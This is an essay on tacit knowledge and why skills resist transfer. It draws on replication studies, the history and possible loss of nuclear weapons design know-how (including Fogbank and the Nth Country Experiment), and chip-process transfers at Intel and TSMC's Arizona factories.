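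Trust mattered because it kept people trying. If you believed that anyone could learn to ride a bicycle in a minute, you would fall off a few times and conclude that it was impossible. Collins therefore proposed that scientists publish how hard an experiment was. In his imaginary example, a team needed 17 months and about 165 runs to get its first result, and now needs about seven runs for each new sample. This information would be easy to write down and could have given the Glasgow team a reason to keep going, although it would not have shown them how much grease to use.

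### What later replications add

Peterson and Panofsky (2021), in *Self-correction in science*, distinguish between repeating an experiment to check a claim and repeating it to use the result. The laser builders wanted to use the result, and three of the seven British laboratories mainly wanted the beam for other experiments. Since then, the best evidence on how much published papers leave out has come from people checking claims.

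The largest such effort in cancer research set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that none of the papers described an experiment fully enough for the team to design a protocol without asking the original authors. The team needed only a few clarifications for 17 experiments, but moderate, strong or extreme ones for 99. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help or did not reply. Even after other scientists had reviewed the protocols, two-thirds of those the team tried to carry out needed changes. The team completed 50 experiments.

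This agrees, on a much larger scale, with what Collins found about written sources. But the missing details were mostly things like catalogue numbers, how densely the cells were growing, or how many cells to inject into a mouse. Anyone with the laboratory notebook could have typed them out. So although the study is good evidence that scientific papers are incomplete, it gives fairly weak support to the idea that the missing knowledge is hard to put into words.

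Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) examine skills more directly in *Replication After Collins*. They followed 16 publicly funded replications in the Netherlands, mostly through interviews, and watched some of the experiments. The researchers doing the replications first assumed they could simply follow the original procedure, but many had to consult the original authors. One said her team could not have repeated the analysis otherwise, even though the paper was good. Running the experiments also took training. One research assistant had to be "strict and cold" enough to cause stress in volunteers, which she learned by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor liked her trainees to take part as volunteers first so that they would know how it felt.

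Psychologists lack the laser builders' clear test of success. Members of one team repeating a study in which 98% of participants had behaved as predicted argued about whether 75% or 50% would count as a successful replication. When researchers do not agree on the correct result, a failure may mean that the original finding was wrong or that the people repeating the study lacked the skill. Collins and Evans argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that scientists doing novel research can then choose between conflicting results only by judging each other's competence. The Dutch teams tried to avoid such disputes by agreeing on their criteria before collecting data, though some still disagreed afterwards about what the results meant.

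The same ambiguity affects attempts to measure how much skill matters. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* re-examined a large set of psychology replications whose organizers had rated in advance how much expertise each would need. For studies that needed at least moderate expertise, most of the replicated effects were close to zero, with a few much larger ones. The studies that needed little expertise did not show this pattern. The pattern would be expected if some teams lacked the necessary skill, but it could also arise if many of the more difficult original studies had reported false effects.

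### Individual skill or group ability?

None of this shows that a laboratory knows something that its members do not. The sapphire skill was tacit, but it seems to have belonged to individuals. Checkhov took it to Glasgow by himself, and a member of the Glasgow team who had worked with him later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The four laser transfers that involved long stays also suggest that individuals held the skill, although Collins did not test whether a single visitor could have built the laser alone.

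The laser that worked partly because of its transformer is a different case, because its builders had apparently not recognized how important that component was. Pooling everything they knew would not have revealed it, so it was not even distributed knowledge in the logicians' sense. Some of the laboratory's ability was in its equipment. If they had replaced the transformer with another model, the laser might have stopped working, and nobody there would have known why.

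## Whether the knowledge to build nuclear weapons can be lost

The laser and sapphire teams were trying to acquire a skill, but organizations may also lose skills. The best-known argument about this concerns nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Most people assume that the bomb cannot be uninvented. One group of American scholars compared its discovery to that of fire and wrote that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article, essentially unchanged, in *Knowing Machines*.

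Their argument starts from the premise that written knowledge lasts longer than skill. Physics textbooks will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but skills decay when people stop practising them and die out if the people who have them train nobody else. No complete set of instructions exists for a lost skill, so anyone who wants it back has to work it out again, which may be as hard as it was the first time. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of making flint tools, but they can't be sure that they work the flint as their ancestors did.

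If designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, that knowledge might disappear once everyone has stopped designing them for long enough, perhaps two generations. Governments could still get the weapons back, but they would have to reinvent them, even with diagrams and old weapons to look at. To find out whether design does depend on tacit knowledge, MacKenzie and Spinardi looked at the history of the first bombs, interviews with designers and the record of later national programmes. They did not discuss whether a long pause in design was likely or desirable.

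Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs, began with most of the physics it needed. The physicist Eugene Wigner warned his friend Edward Teller not to join because the work would be too easy. The first plan had room for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The laboratory had taken on some work originally meant for another site, but it had also met many engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this leaves a gap in their case, because the physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, which they could have looked up or hired people to supply, rather than skills that nobody had written down.

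### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. The interviewers had no security clearance, so they asked how people design weapons and avoided asking what the designs contain.

Designers use large computer programs, called codes, to predict how a weapon will perform. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it was within 25% of the measured energy of the explosion. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers therefore needed judgement, by which they meant a feel for what will work and for which parts of a code to trust. One of them had tried to write all this down in a classified textbook but found that he couldn't because, he said, it was "too dynamic".

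New designers developed judgement by working alongside older ones and comparing their predictions with test results. Someone with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful, and full training could take ten. In the late 1980s, the United States had only about fifty to seventy fully experienced designers, depending on the estimate.

The interviewees also described judgement as partly collective. Younger designers took their results to senior ones for review, and many colleagues examined each design before it went into production. One weapons scientist wrote that the laboratories' scientific judgement was broader than any individual's experience, which comes close to saying that the group holds knowledge that no single member has. The claim is plausible, since reviewers who each notice different mistakes will together approve better designs than any of them would alone.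 But pooling individual skills could produce the same benefit, and nobody seems to have compared the group's judgement with that of its best member.

This testimony may be biased, because many designers opposed a complete ban on nuclear testing, and it helped their case to say that only people with experience of tests could look after the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes, denied the role of tacit knowledge. Their evidence has another limitation, which they could not answer as well. Nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on highly refined weapons, whose performance can be sensitive to small changes. Cruder weapons are less sensitive, so they may need much less judgement.

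### Programmes that started again

If written knowledge were enough, a country that had it should have been able to skip most of the work that the Americans did. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the programmes for which good histories exist:

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Personal contact with a successful team | Began by trying to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
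| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team worked from a detailed diagram and description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. Nobody who had worked on the American project joined them. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

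Britain had more information to work from, since more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. They had left the written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the Americans' work. They could describe the finished product clearly but often couldn't say how to make it, because none of them had taken part in every aspect of the work. The team's final design differed from the one they had set out to copy.

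China reportedly gave Pakistan a complete, tested design. Pakistani engineers still spent several years working on it, and an American official reportedly said that a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

These histories fit the idea that tacit knowledge matters, but the dates are weaker evidence for it than they seem. All of these countries had to produce their own nuclear material, which was a huge industrial task, so historians can't tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The countries also differed in money, urgency and available staff. Britain had the most personal contact but took longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. On a simple view of tacit knowledge, Britain should have been faster. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the dates don't show how long it takes to design a weapon.

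The evidence from failed tests is also mixed. The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952 with access to all of Los Alamos's documents but few people who had designed a weapon. Its first two tests failed, the next was disappointing, and it did not succeed until 1955. But the newcomers had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so the failures may have been due to ambition as much as inexperience. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede is evidence against a strong version of their view.

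The historian Michael Dennis reached a more modest conclusion from much the same evidence. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he argues that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but is likely to make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He also points out that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit. A method for copying DNA once required a technician with "golden hands", and laboratories now buy a machine that does it. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered this possibility for weapons in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article. They replied that Iraq had bought a great deal of key equipment and still needed time to learn how to use it, but they did not rule out that somebody prepared to take short cuts could put together a crude weapon reasonably quickly.

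### The Nth Country Experiment

Three decades earlier, Livermore had run an experiment that seems to suggest the opposite. In the early 1960s, American officials worried about which country would get the bomb next, and they called it the "Nth" country. In 1964, the laboratory asked two young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, they did about three person-years of work and finished in 1967. An experienced Livermore designer later told them that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

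The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could produce a credible design. Many people have drawn a broader lesson. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), for example, says the experiment showed that the limiting factor was access to nuclear material, not scientific know-how.

The project is good evidence that capable people can learn to design a basic weapon without an apprenticeship. But James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited its report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. He said that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known. As with the sapphire crystals, knowing that somebody else had succeeded gave them a good reason to keep trying.

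To keep experienced designers from giving anything away, the organizers required all communication between the physicists and the supervising committee to be in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told the physicists that they were on the right track. This was a sensible precaution against passing on tacit knowledge, but it may not have been enough. Nautilus reports that when the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. If so, the physicists had help from designers whose judgement the experiment was supposed to exclude.

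Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment couldn't test the skills needed to turn a design into a working object. The test that ended the project was hypothetical, and the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had the workshops, factories and staff to build the weapon. The Soviet and British teams had met most of their problems in these areas. Frank seems to have thought that a design on paper was only a small part of what a country would need. In his introduction to a briefing on the project, he said that stolen official blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer "knowledge and understanding".

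So the experiment mostly weakens the part of the uninvention argument that rests on designers' judgement. If three good physicists could produce a credible basic design in three years, a country returning to the problem after two generations could presumably do the same, as long as its libraries had survived. The experiment does much less to weaken the claim that manufacturers would have to relearn their part. An agency's later attempt to restart production of a single material gives better evidence about that claim.

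### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped production in the early 1990s and dismantled the factory, keeping only a small pilot plant. In 2000, the government began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, and needed Fogbank again.

In *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the responsible agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had lost knowledge of how to make the material. NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

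NNSA knew this from the start and rated Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new factory early, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. In the meantime, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and the agency would consider developing a substitute material. GAO found that NNSA had carried out none of these measures properly:

- The factory opened about a year late. Its schedule had been unrealistic, the agency and its contractor had disagreed about safety rules, and the manager of the warhead programme had no authority over construction.
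- Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the agency moved the money to other programmes. It resumed in 2004, and staff then learned that certain techniques made a large difference to the quality of the material, but they did less of this work than planned.
- The agency dropped the idea of a substitute, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned that this assumption is often wrong.

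In March 2007, staff discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing the substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant ready, including maintaining its technicians' skills while they waited.

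### Lost knowledge or bad management?

GAO blamed poor risk management, pointing out that the factory's one-year delay matched the programme's almost exactly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, went further when newspapers presented Fogbank as a sign of a decaying workforce. Its *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) argues that bad planning and "managerial incompetence" mattered at least as much as missing expertise.

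The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints a reply in which NNSA said it "did not lose the recipe" and had met the difficulties anyone should expect when starting to make a complex material. The agency blamed the decision to close the factory and admitted that retirements had "further complicated" the work. It added that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original.

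NNSA had good reason to play down an embarrassing loss, but its reply can be partly reconciled with GAO's finding. The agency could have kept the recipe and lost the people who knew how to make it work. That would explain why it needed two years to relearn the process despite saying it had never forgotten it.

Lost knowledge and bad management also both contributed to the delay. The agency's managers wasted time, but they needed so much of it because the knowledge was gone. If the original staff had still been there, a factory that opened a year late might have left enough time to get production right, and if the managers had kept to their plan, the lost knowledge might have caused no delay. GAO says only that delays and extra costs might have been avoided.

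Los Alamos later published its own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, written by critics of the weapons programme, notes that officials had used the Fogbank crisis to argue for new warheads, and takes the article as proof that the agency had only needed to give the work some priority. People also often cite the article for the claim that the original makers had not understood why their process worked. If that is true, better records would not have been enough, just as they would not have been for the laser whose builders overlooked its transformer. The makers' successors would have had to learn something the makers never knew, as well as recover what the agency had lost.

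Fogbank supports a fairly weak form of the uninvention argument. An organization lost the ability to make something within about a decade of closing a factory, far sooner than two generations. It regained that ability after a year's delay, at a small cost for a programme worth billions. But it did so inside a working weapons complex, with a pilot plant, a national laboratory and samples in old warheads. A country that had closed everything would have none of these, though it might still have its documents.

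### After the tests stopped

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought some knowledge might disappear even if nobody disarmed. The United States ended underground nuclear testing in 1992, so its designers can no longer check their judgement against a real explosion. A physicist who started at a weapons laboratory at 27 and had ten years' experience when testing ended would be 71 in 2026. Fewer and fewer people with such experience remain to judge whether changes in an ageing warhead matter.

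The laboratories have tried to replace that experience. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005), who studied Livermore, describes weapons scientists training their successors through simulations and trying to use modern physics to interpret test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and shares knowledge, including new ways of teaching people about weapons.

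Outsiders can't easily judge whether this works. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation claimed in 2009 that Americans knew more about their warheads than when they were testing them. That could be true of explicit knowledge, such as better models and measurements, even while the designers' judgement was disappearing. But only a test would show whether the models are a good enough substitute. The Navy had a similar concern about Fogbank, and preferred the original material to a substitute because the original had been through nuclear tests.

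More recent work on disarmament treats the loss of skill as only one part of the process. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that a country would have to unmake all of it to make disarmament as hard as possible to reverse. Fogbank fits this description better than it fits an explanation based on lost expertise alone. The skilled staff left after the factory closed, and even if the agency had rehired all of them, it would have had nowhere to make the material.

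## Moving chip manufacturing from one factory to another

Chipmakers have had serious trouble moving a working process from one of their own factories to another, even though they have advantages that the people copying lasers or remaking Fogbank lacked. The original factory is still running, the people who know the process still work there, and they have little reason to hide anything from their colleagues.

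Chips are made on thin discs of silicon called wafers, each of which holds many chips. *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998), a thesis about the American chipmaker Intel, describes the basic steps. One machine covers the wafer with a thin film. Another shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and a developer dissolves part of the coating. A third machine etches away the film this uncovers. Other steps add impurities that change how the silicon conducts electricity. The factory repeats these steps layer by layer until the wafer holds millions of transistors and the wiring that connects them.

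Suppose a process has 500 steps, and each one ruins a few chips at random. If each step spares 99.9% of the chips, the yield, meaning the share of chips that work, is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. If each step spares 99.8%, the yield is only about 37%. A factory working at the lower standard ruins just one more chip in a thousand at each step, but ends up with about two-fifths fewer chips to sell. For a yield of 90%, each step would have to spare about 99.98%.

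Engineers also can't learn much from the final yield about where a fault is. If one of the 500 steps starts ruining ten chips in a thousand instead of one, the yield falls from 60.6% to 60.1%. Engineers would have to test tens of thousands of chips to be reasonably sure that anything had changed, and they still wouldn't know which step had caused it. They take measurements during the process, such as the thickness of a film, but these cover only the properties they have thought to measure.

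Real steps also affect one another, which this calculation ignores. Chris McDonald, an Intel engineer, gives examples in *Intel Technology Journal Q4, 1998* (Chao and Splinter, 1998), an issue about manufacturing. As chip features got smaller, barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water began to affect the results. In one case, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a "catastrophic effect". Nobody would put a hose's length in a recipe before learning that it mattered, just as the builders of one early laser would not have specified its transformer.

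### Why Intel's factories got different results

In the same issue, Mike Splinter, who ran Intel's manufacturing group, recalls that in the 1980s, yields fell whenever Intel moved a new technology into production, then slowly recovered. People called this the "Intel U" after the shape of the dip on a graph. Craig Barrett, a former chairman of Intel, describes a related problem in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009). About six large plants nominally ran the same technology, but with different equipment and recipes, and moving a product from one plant to another was "next to impossible".

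Fong attributes the dip to the way Intel judged transfers. The receiving factory got a list of electrical and physical measurements that its chips had to match, but it could choose its own equipment and techniques. Its engineers saw the transfer as a chance to fix whatever they thought was wrong with the process. This approach seems to have worked well enough when processes were simpler.

McDonald describes how Intel moved a more complex process, its 1.0-micron process, to three factories. Chipmakers at the time named each generation of technology after the size of its smallest features in microns, or thousandths of a millimetre. The first factory was new and roughly matched the development line, although its yields fell behind for a while when the developers concentrated on improving yield and the factory concentrated on increasing volume. The other two already made other chips, and they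 changed the new process to suit their existing equipment and methods. Task forces needed several months to bring them up to standard, and by then the first factory had improved further. In effect, each factory had to learn the same things separately.

The next generation, at 0.8 microns, went worse. A reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and yields took about a year to match. Intel had sent its own factory a complete process that worked, but the staff there did not know which changes to it were safe, and the development engineers may not have known either.

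Each change also makes a fault harder to trace. If a fault might come from two changes acting together, there are 45 pairs to consider after ten changes and 190 after twenty.

### Copy Exactly!

Intel addressed this problem with a method called Copy Exactly!, which it developed for the 0.5-micron generation in the early 1990s. The new factory had to copy everything that might affect the process or the way people ran it. The only exceptions were details that were physically impossible to copy, such as the supply voltage, which might be different in Europe, and changes with an overwhelming competitive benefit.

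Plant managers were used to running their factories as they liked. Barrett told Stanford eCorner that when he announced the new approach to 21 senior manufacturing executives, one asked whether they would get to vote on it. Barrett answered that they would, but that he had 22 votes.

Engineers compared the new factory with the development line at four levels:

1. **Inputs.** They matched the gas flows, temperatures, pressures and electrical power that went into each machine, along with its software, the diameter of its pipes and even the number of bends in them.
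2. **The result of each step.** They compared measurements such as the thickness and electrical resistance of a film.
3. **Test structures.** They built simple devices on the wafer, such as capacitors and long winding strips of metal, to check how groups of steps worked together.
4. **The finished product.** They compared the characteristics of the chips themselves.

At each level, the engineers ran statistical tests, and they went on to the next level only if the two factories matched. If the factories didn't match, the engineers had to find the cause, going back to the inputs of the previous level if necessary. They were not supposed to compensate by adjusting the process. For example, if a film was too thin, running the machine for longer could make the thickness match, but some other property that nobody measured might not match.

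Intel also tried to keep small differences from returning. Engineers from both sites audited both production lines and wrote plans to correct every difference. The sites used the same training and operating documents. Suppliers could improve their products, but had to introduce the changes on the development line first. McDonald describes a list of questions and answers for engineers who thought they had found a harmless exception. One question was whether they could use a different pump, with fewer bends in the vacuum line, if the pressure was the same. The answer was no, because the pressure might match under ideal conditions but not while it was changing or after the equipment had aged.

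### How a change got approved

The rules still applied after the new factory opened. Engineers had to make any change to the process at every site, normally within a week of each other or on an agreed schedule. Fong describes how they got permission. An engineer took the idea to a team with at least one member from each factory, which rated the risk and decided whether to sponsor it. The engineer then wrote a "white paper" giving the reasons for the change, its possible effects and a test plan. For changes that could affect the wafers, a second team of specialists checked the plan and the data. A control board gave final approval. Reviewers read more than 75 white papers a week.

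Fong followed one small proposal through this system while working at Intel. The furnaces could hold a second batch of wafers in a rack while they processed the first, which would save time, but the factories were not using this feature for the latest process. Engineers at the development site wanted the furnace to start the second batch immediately. Engineers at the other factories thought that was too risky, since a faulty furnace could then ruin two batches before anyone noticed. The two groups agreed to make the furnace wait until somebody had measured the first batch.

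A member of the control board then asked whether the waiting wafers would collect dust. Intel had used the racks for two generations of technology, but none of the earlier white papers contained data on this. An experiment found no significant difference between wafers in the rack and wafers stored outside it. Another engineer asked whether heat from the furnace might make a layer of oxide grow on the waiting wafers. A second experiment, with 25 wafers, found no growth. The board approved the change only after this second experiment.

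Two experiments and several meetings were a lot of work for a change in how people load a furnace, but Intel now had a record of something its engineers had relied on for years without checking.

### Copying what nobody understands

Copy Exactly! is based on the principle that engineers who don't know which details matter should copy all of them. Unlike the British group whose copy of a laser failed, Intel's engineers could measure the original, go back to it as often as they wanted and use the same suppliers.

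This method can transfer a capability without making the knowledge behind it explicit. If the second factory installs a hose of the same length, its electrodes will stay cool even if nobody at either site knows that the length matters. The method also makes mistakes easier to find. When one of the new factories had a subtle problem with its metal wiring, it differed so little from the original that engineers had only two possible causes to check. Within a week they traced the problem to a typing error in a recipe. McDonald thinks finding it would otherwise have taken many weeks.

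He reports that two new factories matched the development line's yields for the 0.5-micron process, and that by the 0.25-micron generation Intel's factories routinely matched them from the first test wafer. Intel had good reason to advertise these results, and other changes may also have helped. Barrett recalls visiting Japan about twenty times in the 1980s to learn from competitors, and Intel then trained the whole company in statistical quality control. He says manufacturing had improved dramatically by 1990. But McDonald's source for the trouble with the 0.8-micron process is an internal post-mortem from December 1991, which suggests that better discipline alone had not solved the transfer problem.

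The method's drawback is that people can't improve their own factory on their own initiative. Barrett admitted that it "drives a lot of our people nuts", because they think they should be allowed to adjust the process locally. He compared Intel to McDonald's, whose French fries taste the same everywhere. Production engineers had to persuade the development engineers to adopt their ideas, and development engineers needed the factories' support for theirs. But an improvement found at one site reached all of them, so more people were working on each step of the process.

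McDonald warned against using the method to develop a new technology, because that requires creativity. He also thought that established factories should stay matched without being identical at all times, so that one could test an idea before the others adopted it. He advised against spending money on copying things that have no effect on the process. Intel adopted the method because engineers could not tell which things had no effect, so this last advice is hard to follow. According to Barrett, Intel's factories ended up with the same paint and tiles.

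### Evidence from the wider industry

Intel's experience fits research on the wider industry. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that costs fall as a chip factory gains experience because of deliberate work on raising yields. Economists had often treated the fall as a by-product of making more chips. Some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the place where they develop it, so the company effectively loses that knowledge when it moves the process into production.

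They found that three things significantly improved the introduction of new technologies: having a dedicated development facility, having it close to the factory, and having the same equipment in both. The equipment result supports the reasoning behind Copy Exactly! without relying on Intel's own account. The distance result suggests that proximity helps in addition to matching equipment, perhaps because engineers who work close together visit each other more. Companies that can afford a dedicated development facility may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the improvement.

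A new process can also disrupt the ones a factory already runs. Hatch and Mowery found that engineers left the older processes to fix problems with the new one, which slowed learning on the older ones. A company that measured only the new product's yield would therefore underestimate how much a transfer disrupts the factory.

Weber (2002), in *Knowledge transfer and the limits to profitability*, studied how chipmakers and their suppliers solve problems. When a machine goes wrong, each company has some of the knowledge needed to fix it, and the factory loses a great deal of money while they work it out. Because they could not exchange this knowledge quickly enough, experts from one company moved to the other's site. That reduced the losses but led to a shortage of experts. Weber proposed online tools for diagnosing and repairing faults remotely.

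This knowledge is dispersed, but the difficulty Weber describes is mainly one of speed. An expert might be able to explain everything in a week, but that doesn't help if the factory can't wait that long. Some of the knowledge may also be tacit, which would help explain why experts travelled, but travelling can also be faster than writing everything down.

Chipmakers can also fail to pass on what they know from one generation of technology to the next, even when nobody moves to another site. Jim Jozwiak, who worked on training at the memory-chip maker Micron, told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Transferring Skills Getting Harder*, that very few people have all the expertise a course needs. He had to collect it from dozens of engineers, and within months some of it was out of date. David Fried, of the software company Coventor, said that an entirely new team was developing 7-nanometre chips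 and had not learned the lessons of the previous generation.

### Two more transfers that stalled

Transfers between companies tend to be harder, because the receiving company cannot look at everything. William Chen, an adviser to the chip packaging and testing company ASE, described one to Semiconductor Engineering. ASE took over another company's process for fan-out packaging, which spreads a chip's electrical connections over an area larger than the chip. The other company said the process was ready for manufacturing, but getting it to work took "a painful year and two months".

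Chen's two reasons were that the process had not really been ready and that people had trouble understanding what it was. The second sounds like missing know-how, since a list of settings does not explain the materials or why a step works. The first is a different problem, because even a perfect transfer of an unreliable process will reproduce its faults. Someone at the receiving company would find it hard to tell the two problems apart, just as the Glasgow physicists at first could not tell a poor piece of sapphire from poor technique.

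The other case involves Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. In 1996 it set up WaferTech, a factory in Camas, Washington, as a joint venture with three of its customers. Patel, Lee and Koch report in *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (2025) that almost every cost exceeded the estimates and that relations between the local managers and headquarters became strained. TSMC sent a senior vice president to fix the problems. Operations took four years to return to normal, and profit margins on identical products were still 20–25% lower than in Taiwan.

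Missing know-how is a weaker explanation here, because WaferTech could make the same products as the Taiwanese factories, though less profitably. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later blamed problems with costs, people and culture, and said he had been "extremely naive" to expect costs like those in Taiwan. Some of the trouble with people and culture may have come from unwritten ways of working that did not transfer, but higher American costs would have reduced the margin even if they had.

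### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC tried again in 2020, when it announced a factory in Arizona. By then it made most of the world's advanced chips, almost all of them in Taiwan. TSMC originally said the first Arizona factory would start volume production in 2024, then postponed the date to 2025. The factory started in the last quarter of 2024, ahead of the postponed date, according to *台積電衝先進製程*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN.

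TSMC sent more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers to Arizona on three-year assignments, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). The company also brought over building contractors who had worked on its Taiwanese factories for years. Patel and colleagues count five main construction companies, three from Taiwan and two from the United States.

The results were better than many had expected. In October 2024, Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC Arizona, said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Taiwanese factories had been running the process for more than two years, so engineers had already solved most of its problems. Most of the early Arizona chips were also small, around 100 square millimetres, while a factory in Taiwan was making chips of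 nearly 800 square millimetres for Nvidia.

Size matters because a larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw. Suppose wafers have an average of one fatal flaw, placed at random, in every 10 square centimetres. The chance that a chip with an area of A square centimetres has none is

yield = e^(−0.1 × A)

This gives a yield of about 90% for a chip of 1 square centimetre and about 45% for a chip of 8 square centimetres. Two equally good factories could therefore report very different yields if their chips differ in size. Arizona's lead of four percentage points is hard to reconcile with a transfer that had gone badly wrong, but it does not show that the Arizona factory was better than the Taiwanese ones.

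Yeh Chun-hsien, the head of Taiwan's National Development Council, said in May 2026 that mass production had succeeded on the first try. According to *TSMC Arizona Project Turns Profit Amid Water and Labour Hurdles*, TSMC had told him it was surprised by how smoothly the trial run went. The Arizona business lost about $1.25 billion over the four years from 2021, then made a profit of $514 million in its first full year of production.

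Taiwan News reports that that profit fell by 99% in the third quarter of 2025, from NT$4.2 billion to NT$41 million (about $1.3 million). By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to NT$17.3 billion, according to TrendForce. Profit is only a rough guide to output, since it also depends on prices and on how the company accounts for the cost of new buildings.

TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), bringing the planned total to $265 billion. By October 2026 it had finished building a second factory there, which is due to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). A third was under construction. Monica Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that TSMC plans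 to start moving equipment into the third factory in September 2027 and has begun preparing the site for a fourth.

Arizona is still behind Taiwan, however. Chipmakers now label their generations in nanometres, with lower numbers for newer generations. The first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips and the second will make 3-nanometre ones, but TSMC has made 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan since late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. Politics may explain part of this gap, since Taiwan has debated limiting how advanced TSMC's foreign factories can be.

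### Know-how or everything else?

If TSMC had failed to transfer much of its know-how to Arizona, the most likely sign would have been a low yield, but the yield was good. The company told Yeh that its main difficulties there were water and other utilities, complicated regulations, slow visas and a shortage of labour. Patel and colleagues say that getting permits takes about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. Permits and water would have been a problem even if TSMC's engineers could have written down everything they knew.

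Costs are harder to interpret. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first, and by three to four later as it builds more of them. The reduction could include the cost of inexperienced staff learning the work as well as higher wages and more expensive materials, but the forecast does not separate them.

Suppliers are another part of the explanation. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, has said that in Taiwan the company can get anything it needs within an hour. Many of its raw-material suppliers have not set up in Arizona. Its Taiwanese factories also run their own gas systems, but in Arizona an outside company, Linde, supplies the gas. An outage at Linde's plant in 2025 sent impure gas into the factory and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. Patel and colleagues connect this to the collapse in profit that quarter, whereas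 Taiwan News emphasizes costs and the second factory. Intel's rules would have required somebody to justify this difference in gas supply. But gas plants can fail anywhere, so the accident does not prove that the arrangement was a mistake.

The labour shortage is partly a shortage of know-how. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told President Trump that expanding in Arizona within five years would be "very, very difficult" because there were too few skilled workers, according to Fortune (2025). Higher pay might solve a shortage of willing workers, but if new workers have to learn the job from experienced colleagues, TSMC has to take those colleagues away from its factories in Taiwan, where it is building 13 more. An earlier report by Chen lists talent, equipment maintenance and corporate culture among the areas where industry sources thought Arizona lagged behind Taiwan. All three could involve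 unwritten knowledge held by people in Taiwan.

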